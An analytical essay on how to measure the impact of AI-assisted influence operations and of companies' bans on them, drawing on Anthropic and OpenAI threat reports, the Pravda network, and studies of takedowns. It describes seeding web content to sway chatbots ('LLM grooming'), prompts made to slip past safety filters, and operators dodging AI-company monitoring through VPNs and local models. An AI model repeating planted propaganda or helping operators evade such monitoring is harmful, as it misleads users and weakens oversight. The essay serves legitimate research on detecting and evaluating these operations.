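The second case involved people whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice the impersonation. The impersonators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. It may well have been more convincing because it seemed to come from someone they knew.

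Anthropic rated the operation Two, based on how it distributed material through the group's own media. Anthropic may have had much better evidence about the conversations, because the operators used Claude to analyse about 52,000 archived messages. Investigators could have checked the contacts' replies to see, for example, whether they believed the headline or gave away information. Some of the contacts were inside Iran, which is a good reason to publish only totals.

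### Vague Focus

In *Operation “VAGue Focus”*, OpenAI (2025) assessed the public and private sides of an operation separately. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and posed as staff of two media companies and a consultancy, Visionary Advisory Group. They described these organisations in their prompts as fronts for collecting intelligence.

On the public side, they generated posts for X accounts that posed as journalists and analysts. OpenAI rated this at the low end of Category Two because there was little evidence that real people had picked up or widely shared the posts. Only "Focus Lens News" had many followers, about 17,000. Someone opened that account under a different name in November 2014, posted for three days and then left it silent until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of accounts that operators have taken over and repurposed, so the follower count probably has the same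 flaw as "Kenya Watchtower's".

The follower count could still have helped the operators' private outreach. A researcher who gets a message from an unknown journalist may look at the profile, and 17,000 followers make it look established even if none of them read the posts.

That private work included messages offering $2,000 an hour for interviews on American economic and financial policy, and others offering money for classified documents. The operators also had ChatGPT polish and translate a letter to a US senator about a nomination, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent it. Some messages to researchers and journalists appeared as public replies on social media, but others looked like direct messages and did not turn up in searches.

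OpenAI concluded that it had too little evidence to assess the covert side, which was better than extending the Category Two rating to the whole operation. Investigators who find no copies of a public post have some evidence that it did not spread, but they learn almost nothing from failing to find a direct message, because they would expect that result whether or not the operators had sent it. X could check for the messages, and the senator's staff could check for the letter.

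The covert side also mixed two kinds of impact, espionage and influence. If someone had accepted the $2,000, the operators would have gained information. Only the letter was plainly an attempt to influence a decision.

### Harassment and silence

Operators who harass dissidents usually want to silence them, and an insult can do that even if only the target reads it. The abusive complaints in China's "cyber special operations" needed no public posts. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operator in China who planned a similar campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, especially at the *Uyghur Post*. The plan combined mass complaints with bots and foreign front organisations that would discredit the journalists.

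When complaints lead a platform to suspend a journalist's account, the platform can trace that decision. It knows how many complaints it received, whether they came from linked accounts and whether it reversed the suspension on appeal. To estimate the effect of the complaints, its staff would also have to judge whether they would have suspended the account without them.

A target's decision to say less is harder to measure. Suppose a journalist posts 40 times in the month before an attack and 15 times in the month after, while similar journalists who were not attacked go from 40 posts to 35. The comparison suggests that she would have written 5 fewer posts anyway and that the harassment accounts for the other 20.

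This estimate could be too high or too low. Operators may attack people who are posting more than usual, for instance during a protest, and who would soon have posted less anyway. A baseline of a year instead of a month would reduce this error. The similar journalists used for comparison may also have seen the attack and posted less out of caution, which would make the harassment look less effective than it was.

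Counting posts also misses changes in what people write. The journalist might post as often as before but stop writing about the police or naming her sources. She is the only person who can reliably report that, and she may have good reasons not to tell a researcher.

### Content written for chatbots

Some operators may write for software instead of people. Olejnik and colleagues propose separating human-facing exposure, when a person comes across a post, from machine-facing exposure, when a system such as a search index or a training dataset collects it.

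The main suspected example of such an operation is the Pravda network, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder cites traffic data indicating that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

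In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network's real audience was chatbots, because the network published so much and had so few readers. The group called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a contractor paid per article would also publish millions of pages that few people read.

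The articles could affect a chatbot if its developer trains the model on them or if the chatbot finds them in a web search. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the chatbot the same questions with and without web search.

In March 2025 the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear answer in 18.2 per cent.

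Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this result. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its coding rules, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunking separately, so the last objection depends on how it classified individual answers, and outsiders cannot check that without the coding rules.

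In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, cited Pravda sites, and only four of those used the site to support the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific prompts that closely matched stories on the Pravda sites. The researchers concluded that the cause was "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search finds little except the false story.

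The low rates are informative, but the data-void explanation does not rule out grooming. An operator trying to influence chatbots would have the best chance on subjects that nobody else covers, so grooming would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create data voids artificially, and Lawfare argues that accidental gaps and deliberate seeding both contribute.

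Later studies were larger. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a test in which five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, under 10 per cent of the answers agreed with its narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The sources that AI assistants cite also vary greatly by language. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during that year's Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 per cent of their Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of the English ones and 4.0 per cent of the Latvian ones. Most of those citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1 per cent were to the Pravda network.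 The answers were generally factual. The rate did not rise before the election, which suggests that the assistants' usual way of choosing sources mattered more than a coordinated campaign.

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, found a much higher rate by looking only at data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested subjects, and about 70 per cent of the answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

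These results can all be right because the studies used different questions. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about the war, 2,000 of them about data voids. If it repeats false claims in 70 per cent of its answers to those and 1 per cent of the rest, it gives 1,400 false answers about data voids and 9,980 about everything else. A study of data voids alone would find a rate of 70 per cent, while the overall rate would be about 1.1 per cent. Only the chatbot's developer knows the real mix of questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots.

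Counts of cited propaganda websites can also miss narratives that a chatbot picks up from other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. Judging the content directly works better, but smaller language models often misclassified pages about a claim as endorsing it.

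Together, the studies suggest that the Pravda network has had little effect on chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects. Its effect on answers about obscure subjects is uncertain because the network copies other outlets, so a chatbot might have found the same story elsewhere. Researchers could test this by removing the network's pages from the search results and asking the same questions again. To measure the effect of the pages in training data, a developer would need to compare two versions of a model, one trained with them and one without. TildeOpen's developers filtered the network out of their data, so they would already have the version without them.

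### A framework beyond virality

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), responds to Anthropic's request for new measures. It argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but works poorly for those that do not need wide exposure. It proposes also accounting for individual interactions between people and AI, community integration, and information inherent to models. The cloned activist is an example of the first, and the personas of 2025 are an example of the second. The third fits the Pravda network if models have absorbed its claims in training, but less well if models find those claims by searching.

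The paper also claims that the new framework can accurately measure cases that the scale cannot. That would be difficult to prove, because checking a measure's accuracy requires an independent record of an operation's true effect, and these operations rarely leave one. The three additions also don't obviously cover ghost-written testimony or mass complaints, where the people the operators want to influence may never interact with an AI or a fake friend. The table lists a suitable measure for each of the three additions and the two missing cases.

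| What to assess | Possible measure | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between people and AI | How a person's views or actions change over the conversations, compared with similar people | Whole conversations and later behaviour | The AI company or messaging service has the conversations, and the person knows the rest |
| Community integration | Share of real users who still reply to a persona after a month, compared with genuine new accounts | Replies, follows and private messages over time | The platform |
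| Information inherent to models | How often a model repeats a claim with and without the planted pages in its training data | Training data, two versions of the model and the mix of users' questions | The AI developer |
| Influence on chosen officials | Whether the official received the material and used it | Letters, meeting records, drafts and speeches | The official's staff, and the AI company for drafts |
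| Harassment | Suspensions after complaints, and changes in what the target publishes | Complaint records, old posts and the target's own account | The platform and the target |

Outsiders can do part of this work, such as counting public replies to a known persona or asking a chatbot questions. For the last two rows, the most useful witnesses may not know that an operation targeted them. An AI company that finds a list of 18 lawmakers in an operator's files could tell the lawmakers they were targeted and ask whether they ever heard from the front organisation.

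## What the disruption changed

In a typical threat report, the company states that it banned the operators and that their operation had little impact. These statements don't show that the ban kept the impact small, though readers can easily conclude that it did. Showing this requires an estimate of what the operation would have done without the ban.

Good evidence that an operation had little impact can weaken the case that banning it made a difference. An operation that ran for two years with hardly any readers probably would not have gained many more without the ban. Low readership means little if a company caught the operation in its first week, because a genuine newspaper would also have few readers after a week.

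### Growth that nobody saw

In the harbour example, suppose that the chatbot's developer bans two campaigns after five weeks. Each has had 109 views from real islanders.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign A | 20 | 25 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 109 |
| Campaign B | 5 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 51 | 109 |

If the developer published only the totals, the campaigns would look identical. Campaign A would probably have gone on getting about 20 views a week. Campaign B was growing by about 80 per cent a week, and eight more weeks at that rate would have brought it to about 5,600 views a week. That growth might not have lasted, and with numbers this small, one share by a popular islander could explain the whole rise. Still, the ban is more likely to have mattered for B than for A.

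Companies rarely publish weekly figures, but some cases include enough dates for a rough check. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the Facebook Pages defending Konstantin Rudnev in Argentina were all created on 14 or 15 October 2025, so they had gained their few hundred followers in four months at most. Three of the Pages run by the Russian operator who targeted Africa had almost no followers, but they were new, so this is weak evidence that they would have failed.

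The campaign against Sanae Takaichi provides a better test, because platforms missed some of its accounts. One YouTube channel opened on 27 October 2025 and was still up a month later with almost no views, so a ban on 28 October would have prevented almost none. But the accounts that platforms did remove could have drawn more views if they had stayed up.

Researchers would ideally compare banned operations with similar ones that nobody stopped. Companies won't leave an operation running for an experiment, so the closest substitutes are operations that went undetected for a long time. Their audiences ranged from the Stop News newsreader's small following to the hundreds of thousands of subscribers to the Shadow Play channels on YouTube.

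The variation matters because a few successes can dominate the average, so bans can be worthwhile overall even if most of them achieve little. According to one of the updates that the Chinese police user asked ChatGPT to polish, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments. Whole operations may follow a similar pattern. Suppose that 20 operations would each run for a year without interference, with 19 reaching 1,000 people each and one reaching 500,000. Stopping all 20 on their first day would prevent about 26,000 exposures per ban on average, but 19 of the bans would prevent only 1,000 each.

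In 2021, Facebook made the strongest public claim of this kind, reporting that it had disrupted more campaigns "early, before they could build an audience". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), reviewing the evidence on measures against disinformation, noted that outsiders could not check the claim and that other major platforms had not made similar ones. An outside review of Twitter, leaked by a former executive, found that analysts could not "measure the effectiveness of action and enforcement" because the company did not preserve the information they needed.

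### Operators who came back

A ban can also fail through displacement, when a disrupted operation moves to other accounts, platforms or AI models. Wack and colleagues report that after the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly created several similar websites, which also used AI and posed as local news outlets in other American cities.

Social media accounts are just as replaceable. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020) describes 23,750 accounts that Twitter attributed to China. Twitter had suspended about 200,000 accounts belonging to the same state actor ten months earlier. Both figures count only the accounts Twitter caught, so the drop does not show that the operation had shrunk.

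In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it linked to Turkey's ruling party. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, searched for live accounts that seemed to belong to the same network and found that it was still active. They identified 169 accounts as likely direct replacements for suspended ones. That is about 2 per cent of the number removed, but a search for accounts that resemble the old ones would miss any operators who had learned to look different. Twitter later suspended about 30 per cent of the live accounts the researchers had collected.

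If websites are taken down but the accounts that promote them are not, those accounts can promote other sites. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) follows 40 coordinated accounts on X before the 2024 American election. Their links to three websites, including patriotvoice.site, rose after mid-June and fell sharply after mid-July, probably because somebody had taken the sites down. The same accounts increasingly promoted a fourth website, newsartificial.com. This looks like displacement, though the operators may have planned to promote the fourth site anyway.

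All these cases are biased in the same way, because investigators only write about the returns they notice, and an operator who gives up after a ban leaves nothing to report. The cases show that displacement is common among the networks researchers followed, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of disrupted operations come back.

An operation that returns after a ban may also recover only part of its audience. Suppose that the fake island newspaper has 400 real readers a week when a platform removes it. Three weeks later the firm launches a replacement, which gets 100 readers a week for the next 20 weeks. If readership would otherwise have stayed at 400, the newspaper would have had 9,200 readings over the 23 weeks, counting each reader once a week. The replacement had 2,000, so the ban prevented 7,200, or 78 per cent. An investigator who found the new site might report that the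 ban had failed, while one who checked only the old site would credit the ban with preventing all 9,200.

### Moving to other AI models

When an AI company bans an influence operation, the operators lose a tool but usually keep their audience, because their websites and social media accounts stay up unless somebody else acts. In the Latin American case of October 2026, the local staff who did the front organisation's research could have continued without ChatGPT.

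The tool may also be easy to replace, and the Takaichi campaign is the clearest example. In mid-October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and by the end of the month the user returned with a status report on a campaign that followed five of the six themes in the original plan. One account that used the campaign's hashtag on the art site Pixiv had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI found no sign that they came from its own models. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, if at all.

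Some operators were using several companies' models before any company banned them. The operator who targeted Africa asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and also had ChatGPT alter an image that Gemini had apparently made. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the people it disrupted were increasingly using more than one company's models. A ban by one company hinders such an operator much less, unless the companies share what they know.

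Stop News is a more encouraging case, even though the operators came back. OpenAI found that they generated far fewer images with its models than before the 2024 disruption. The French agency VIGINUM, which examined what the operation published, also found that its use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI reported on it, which suggests that the operators hadn't just switched to other image generators. They put more effort into short videos instead, so the disruption may have changed their methods without reducing their output.

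Operators can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their prompts or ban them. In June 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that this would soon end the visibility that threat reports provide, writing that "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally" (Schneier 2025, *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*).

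The forecast was too strong, because in 2026 OpenAI still caught Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators using ChatGPT, and Anthropic caught others using Claude. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes how the operators of one China-origin campaign hid their location with VPNs to use ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that operators had chosen American AI rather than Chinese models. They evidently thought the hosted models were worth the risk of getting caught.

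But Schneier was right about the direction at least one large organisation was taking. The Chinese police user's reports described heavy use of locally run models for monitoring, translation and writing. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had tried the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. It learned of the programme because one person used ChatGPT to edit reports, a job that Qwen could also have done.

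AI companies cannot tell how many influence operations have moved to local models by counting the ones they catch, because they no longer see those that moved. A platform such as Meta could provide a better measure by giving the companies a sample of AI-written posts from networks it had found independently, so that they could check how many matched their records. If the share that matched fell from year to year, operators would probably be moving to models the companies cannot monitor.

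### Studies of bans

The Carnegie Endowment found "virtually no published research" on whether takedowns reduce the spread or impact of disinformation, although one database listed 326 takedown disclosures by Facebook, Twitter, Google and Reddit between September 2017 and August 2021. The best available evidence comes from a few unusual cases, most of which did not involve covert operations.

The closest evidence is from Venezuela. On 31 October 2013, Twitter closed thousands of accounts that automatically retweeted President Nicolás Maduro. Morales (2019), in *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent*, studied more than 200,000 tweets from the six months around that date. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his work as showing that the discussion became more critical of Maduro after the closure. A likely explanation is that the fake retweets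 had made Maduro look popular and discouraged critics from speaking up. If so, removing fake accounts can change what real people say, even if the accounts' posts persuaded hardly anyone. The design's main weakness is that any other political change at the end of October would look like an effect of the closure.

Caesmann and colleagues had a comparison group for their own study. On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Switzerland and the United Kingdom had not yet done so. The researchers collected 775,616 English-language tweets about the war by 133,276 users in those two countries and five EU members. They scored each tweet by whether it was closer to the language of Russian or Ukrainian officials, and then calculated:

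effect of the ban = change in slant in the EU countries − change in slant in Switzerland and the UK

This method is called difference-in-differences. Like the comparison of the fake newspaper's readers with other islanders, it assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Among users who had interacted with RT or Sputnik before the ban, about 4 per cent of users, pro-Russian slant fell by 63 per cent of its earlier average, compared with 17 per cent among everyone else. The effect on the first group was clear only in the first week. In the second week it was smaller, and the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers could not follow it further because the UK banned the same outlets in the third week. The evidence for a short-lived effect is reasonable, but two weeks is too short to rule out a smaller, lasting one.

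The most active sources of pro-Russian content seemed unaffected. The very top ones, though few, may even have posted more to fill the gap, a kind of displacement in which other people take over the work. RT and Sputnik were well-known outlets with loyal followers. A covert network can return under a new name more easily, but its readers are less likely to look for it.

Bans that are easy to get round can still work, perhaps because many readers won't make even a small effort to follow an operator to a new account, which takes only minutes to open. The Carnegie Endowment describes a study of Ukraine's 2017 ban on the Russian social network VKontakte, in which activity fell even among pro-Russian users, though users could bypass the ban without much trouble.

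Researchers could study influence operations with a method already used on banned influencers. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) compares influencers whom platforms had banned with others they would ban later. The second group is a better baseline than ordinary users because its members were also behaving in ways that get people banned. For the operations that OpenAI has banned since 2024, researchers could, for example, compare views of one banned in March with views of one banned in October. They would need data from the platforms and would have to check that companies don't tend to catch operations just as they start to grow.

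Evidence from ordinary users is less relevant. *The Great Ban* (2024) examines a mass closure of Reddit communities, after which 15.6 per cent of the users studied became inactive and the rest became modestly less toxic. People who post for fun may leave when their community closes, but an influence operator who loses an account still has a client to satisfy and will probably open another.

### The costs of publicity

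Most of these studies concern removal, but companies usually publicise their disruptions too, which can spread the story they wanted to stop. For example, if a fake post reaches 500 real people and convinces 2 per cent of them, the operators have misled 10 people. If a newspaper then covers the threat report for 100,000 readers, and one in a thousand later remembers the false claim but forgets that it was false, the coverage has misled 100 people, ten times as many as the operators did.

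If the operation would have gone on to reach another 20,000 people, stopping it saved 400 from being misled, which easily outweighs the 100. But a quiet ban might have saved the same 400 and avoided the 100, so publicity needs some benefit of its own to be justified.

The United States government's "Think Again, Turn Away" campaign, which began in 2013, argued with Islamic State supporters on Twitter. The campaign backfired by making the accounts that replied to it more visible, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sponsors may also value attention. Thomas Rid argues that Western coverage helped Doppelganger's contractors impress the Kremlin, and his argument applies to any threat report that makes a weak operation sound formidable. Even a ban can be useful as publicity. For example, Russian state media promoted a Spanish-language channel called "¡Censúrame otra vez!" ("Censor me again!").

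Public warnings may also damage trust in elections. Security officials call it "perception hacking" when an operation causes more alarm than its real effect justifies. Eady and colleagues raised a similar possibility about the Russian campaign of 2016. The Obama administration limited its response that year partly because it feared undermining confidence in the result.

The size of this damage is unclear. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment found no direct tests of officials' warnings about foreign influence, only related research. People who expect an attempt at persuasion and plan to resist it tend to hold their original views more firmly, which supports issuing warnings. Corrections also work better when they come from a politician of the audience's own party. But Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, cited by Carnegie, found that warnings on some fake headlines made the unmarked ones seem more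 accurate. People who read that a company has exposed 30 operations might likewise assume that the rest of their feed is genuine.

Researchers could test how threat reports affect readers by randomly assigning people to read nothing, a false story, a report exposing the story, or the same report with figures showing how few people had seen the story. They could then ask participants whether they believed the story and trusted the election. Comparing the two report groups would show whether audience figures prevent some of the harm from publicizing the story.

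The main argument for publicizing influence operations is that it helps other people act. American intelligence agencies judged that repeated public disclosures "probably helped" to counter foreign influence in 2020, by raising public awareness and making it harder for Russia and Iran to deny involvement. The agencies are not allowed to study effects on American politics, so their judgement covers the operators and public awareness but doesn't measure any effect on votes. They also tracked more foreign actors trying to influence the 2020 election than earlier ones.

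Published details about an operation can be useful years later. In May 2024 OpenAI exposed revealscum.com, a website that published personal information about Chinese dissidents, and linked it to the Spamouflage network. The site's logo carried an unusual name, "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The police user's prompts later mentioned a site with the same name, which allowed OpenAI to connect the user's claims to a known operation.

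Companies can get some of these benefits without publicity. Meta privately shared its lead on the operator in Africa with OpenAI, and a private tip can arrive while the accounts are still active. But a company can share privately only with people it already knows, and outsiders can't then make corrections like the one to Stop News's rating. A company that wants outside scrutiny without spreading the falsehood can publish the domains, account names and audience figures, and describe the false story without repeating its headline.

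## Why companies publish, and what they leave out

Companies choose which disruptions to publicise, and most of the operations they have reported so far had little visible impact. This may be because most operations fail, or because successful ones seldom appear in threat reports.

### From operation to published case

An operation appears in an AI company's threat report only if four things happen. The operators have to use a model the company monitors, and the company has to notice them. Its investigators have to establish that the activity is an influence operation and roughly who is behind it. Someone then has to decide the case is worth publishing.

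Weak operations may pass these hurdles more easily. Suppose that in one year, 80 careless operations reach 1,000 real people each and 20 careful ones reach 50,000 each. The careful operators are more likely to run a model on their own computers, and those who do use a monitored chatbot hide their purpose better.

| Stage | Careless operations | Careful operations |
|---|---|---|
| All operations | 80 | 20 |
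| Operators use a monitored model | 60 | 5 |
| The company detects them | 30 | 1 |
| Investigators work out who they are | 20 | 0 |
| The company publishes the case | 10 | 0 |

The ten published operations reached 1,000 people each, but the average across all 100 operations was 10,800. Although the company described each published case accurately, a reader who assumes the ten are typical will underestimate the average reach by a factor of almost eleven.

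Selection can also make the published average too high. Large operations leave more traces, and a company may prefer to write about striking cases. If the company had caught and published ten of the careful operations along with the ten careless ones, the published average would be 25,500, more than twice the true figure. In 2024, for example, Meta disclosed a network, apparently connected to a political party in Bangladesh, with 3.4 million followers across 98 pages. Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta, who study online propaganda, predicted in *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024) that the network would get little attention because it was not run by an adversary that Americans worry about.

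The TechLetters opinion piece *AI propaganda factories* predicts, as Bruce Schneier does, that serious operators will choose local models, and concludes that threat reports will miss the most important operations. The Russian and Iranian operators of October 2026 count against this argument but do not refute it, because nobody knows how many operations on local models did better.

Researchers could estimate how many operations a company misses if a second company searched independently. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake:

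estimated total = (found by the first company × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose OpenAI finds 30 operations that used ChatGPT, Meta separately finds 20 that did, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12, or 50. Together the companies have found 38 different operations, so about 12 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both companies tend to catch the same careless operators, or if one company's tip leads to the other's discovery, as Meta's tip did with the operator who targeted Africa.

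Failing to identify the operators probably keeps fewer cases from being published than the other hurdles do, because companies do not require a full identification. OpenAI has reported on operations when it could name only a likely country of origin.

Outsiders know least about how companies decide what to publish. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its "case studies" illustrate how people combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Cases chosen to illustrate a point are useful for learning about methods, but they are not a random sample. OpenAI had exposed 30 influence operations by October 2026, about one a month, but it has not said how many it investigated.

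### What companies gain from high ratings, low ratings and silence

Low ratings reassure users and regulators that a company's product is not swinging elections. High ratings help to justify the investigators' budget and the company's warnings to governments by showing that the threat is serious. Both can serve as advertising. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the consultancy Forrester, is mainly about cyberattacks. It describes such reports as partly marketing, meant to show that the company detected the misuse, stopped it and added safeguards. They also demonstrate self-regulation to policymakers. Forrester still thinks security teams should read them, because only the AI companies can see this activity.

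Where disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes cases of misuse takes on bad publicity that its silent rivals avoid. Suppose 20 influence operations misuse each of two chatbots, and one developer publishes eight cases while the other publishes none. Newspapers will run eight stories about the first chatbot, and the second will look safer. Forrester argues that when some companies publish, they also put pressure on the others to do the same.

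Companies generally seem to stay silent about harms caused by AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

OpenAI cannot be publishing only to reassure people, because it has published several ratings of Four and one of Five. It also isn't trying only to alarm them, since it rated most operations One or Two and lowered Stop News from Three to Two after outside researchers showed that the operation's partnerships were fake. That correction is good evidence that OpenAI responds to outsiders' findings. But it made the operation look weaker, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would as readily raise a rating that was too low.

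OpenAI's Five for Dark Clark is weaker evidence of candour than the Four it gave the Iranian operation's articles. OpenAI concluded that Dark Clark had wide effects, but it mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, not campaign material. A company loses less by giving a high rating to an operation that its product did little to help. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and pitches that got them into real outlets. OpenAI described its model's part in those articles as well as rating them Four, which is hard to explain as an attempt to reassure readers.

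Another pattern fits both motives. In June and August 2026, OpenAI reported that operations had reached few people, then gave a reason to take them seriously anyway. The reason was the infrastructure the operators had built in the Burke Institute case, and their apparent intentions in the June cases. Both reasons may be sound, since an unsuccessful operation can still be a warning. But if a company always gives such a reason, it will never report that a case didn't matter.

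In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing how persuasive its models were as part of its safety framework, although recent models had reached "medium" risk on that measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Outsiders now depend more on what the company's investigators find after release and choose to publish.

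### The campaigns against data centres and OpenAI

OpenAI had a stake in the subject of its June 2026 report, which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It named the first group's campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators seemed to belong to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips in English claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Some of the comics drew on a regional newspaper's accurate reporting about a power grid operator's auctions. X accounts posing as Americans posted the material with links to real news stories.

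OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a second audience of Chinese people abroad. The operators created fake personas of immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States, and had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer there to talk about the country's failures. If he had agreed, his followers would have heard the criticism from a real person.

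The second group of accounts produced "Tech and Tariffs", a campaign of cartoons and comments that presented American tariffs as a bid for technological dominance. The prompts specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. The accounts that posted the cartoons appeared to belong to a wider network on X, some of whose members claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI called the claims entirely false.

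The evidence linking the accounts that complained about stolen data to the operators is indirect. None of those accounts seem to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its own records to make the connection. It relied on reposts and on one occasion when accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within hours of each other. That is reasonable evidence of coordination, but outsiders would struggle to examine the accounts that quoted the tweet because X has since suspended them.

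#### One rating or two?

OpenAI gave only one rating, in the impact section of the Tech and Tariffs case. The rating was Category One, for activity on a single platform with no evidence of breakout. The data-centre case has no impact section, but OpenAI says in the report's introduction and conclusion that neither campaign gained much authentic engagement.

Journalists interpreted this differently. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* applied the Category One rating to the data-centre campaign. CyberScoop reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2", but no Category Two appears in OpenAI's report. Ben Nimmo may have given the second number on a call with reporters that week, or CyberScoop may have been mistaken.

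A rating of Two would suit the data-centre campaign, which was active on several platforms. OpenAI may therefore have rated Tech and Tariffs correctly and published no rating for the data-centre campaign. If the single rating was meant to cover both, it was too low for the data-centre campaign. OpenAI could clarify which it meant in one sentence, and a separate impact section for each campaign could have prevented the confusion.

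#### The political framing

OpenAI described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and of a "democratic AI ecosystem", and presented its reports as a way to resist "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It also compared itself to mining companies attacked by the pro-China network Spamouflage. In 2022 the network attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, and it later attacked two other firms. China's five-year plan at the time named rare-earth materials as a priority, and the next plan gives AI the same status.

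The comparison makes it plausible that Beijing's supporters would attack a leading American AI company. It is weak evidence that the government ordered this campaign, because China's five-year plans prioritize so many industries that almost any large technology company would match one. OpenAI could not determine which institution the Tech and Tariffs operators worked for.

CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it has sought funding for data centres in the United States. It added that the company had not claimed that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to data centres. Nimmo told reporters that the debate predated the operation and that he saw no sign that the operation had succeeded.

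Polling supports him. A Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans, or roughly 185 million adults, opposed data centres in their communities. Even if the campaign had reached 10,000 real people and turned them all against data centres, they would make up about 0.005 per cent of the opponents. Other polls find less opposition. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a Harvard/MIT survey with 32 per cent opposed and 40 per cent in favour, but even that would leave tens of millions of people whose opposition the campaign cannot explain.

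#### How others used the report

The idea that China was behind the opposition was already popular when OpenAI published on 10 June. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story from the same day, traces it through the previous weeks. In May the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, blamed some of the opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data centre in Utah, accused a local nonprofit and a consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. That is hard to reconcile with the millions that, according to the nonprofit, O'Leary had alleged. In early June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, asked for a government briefing on Chinese influence in the debate.

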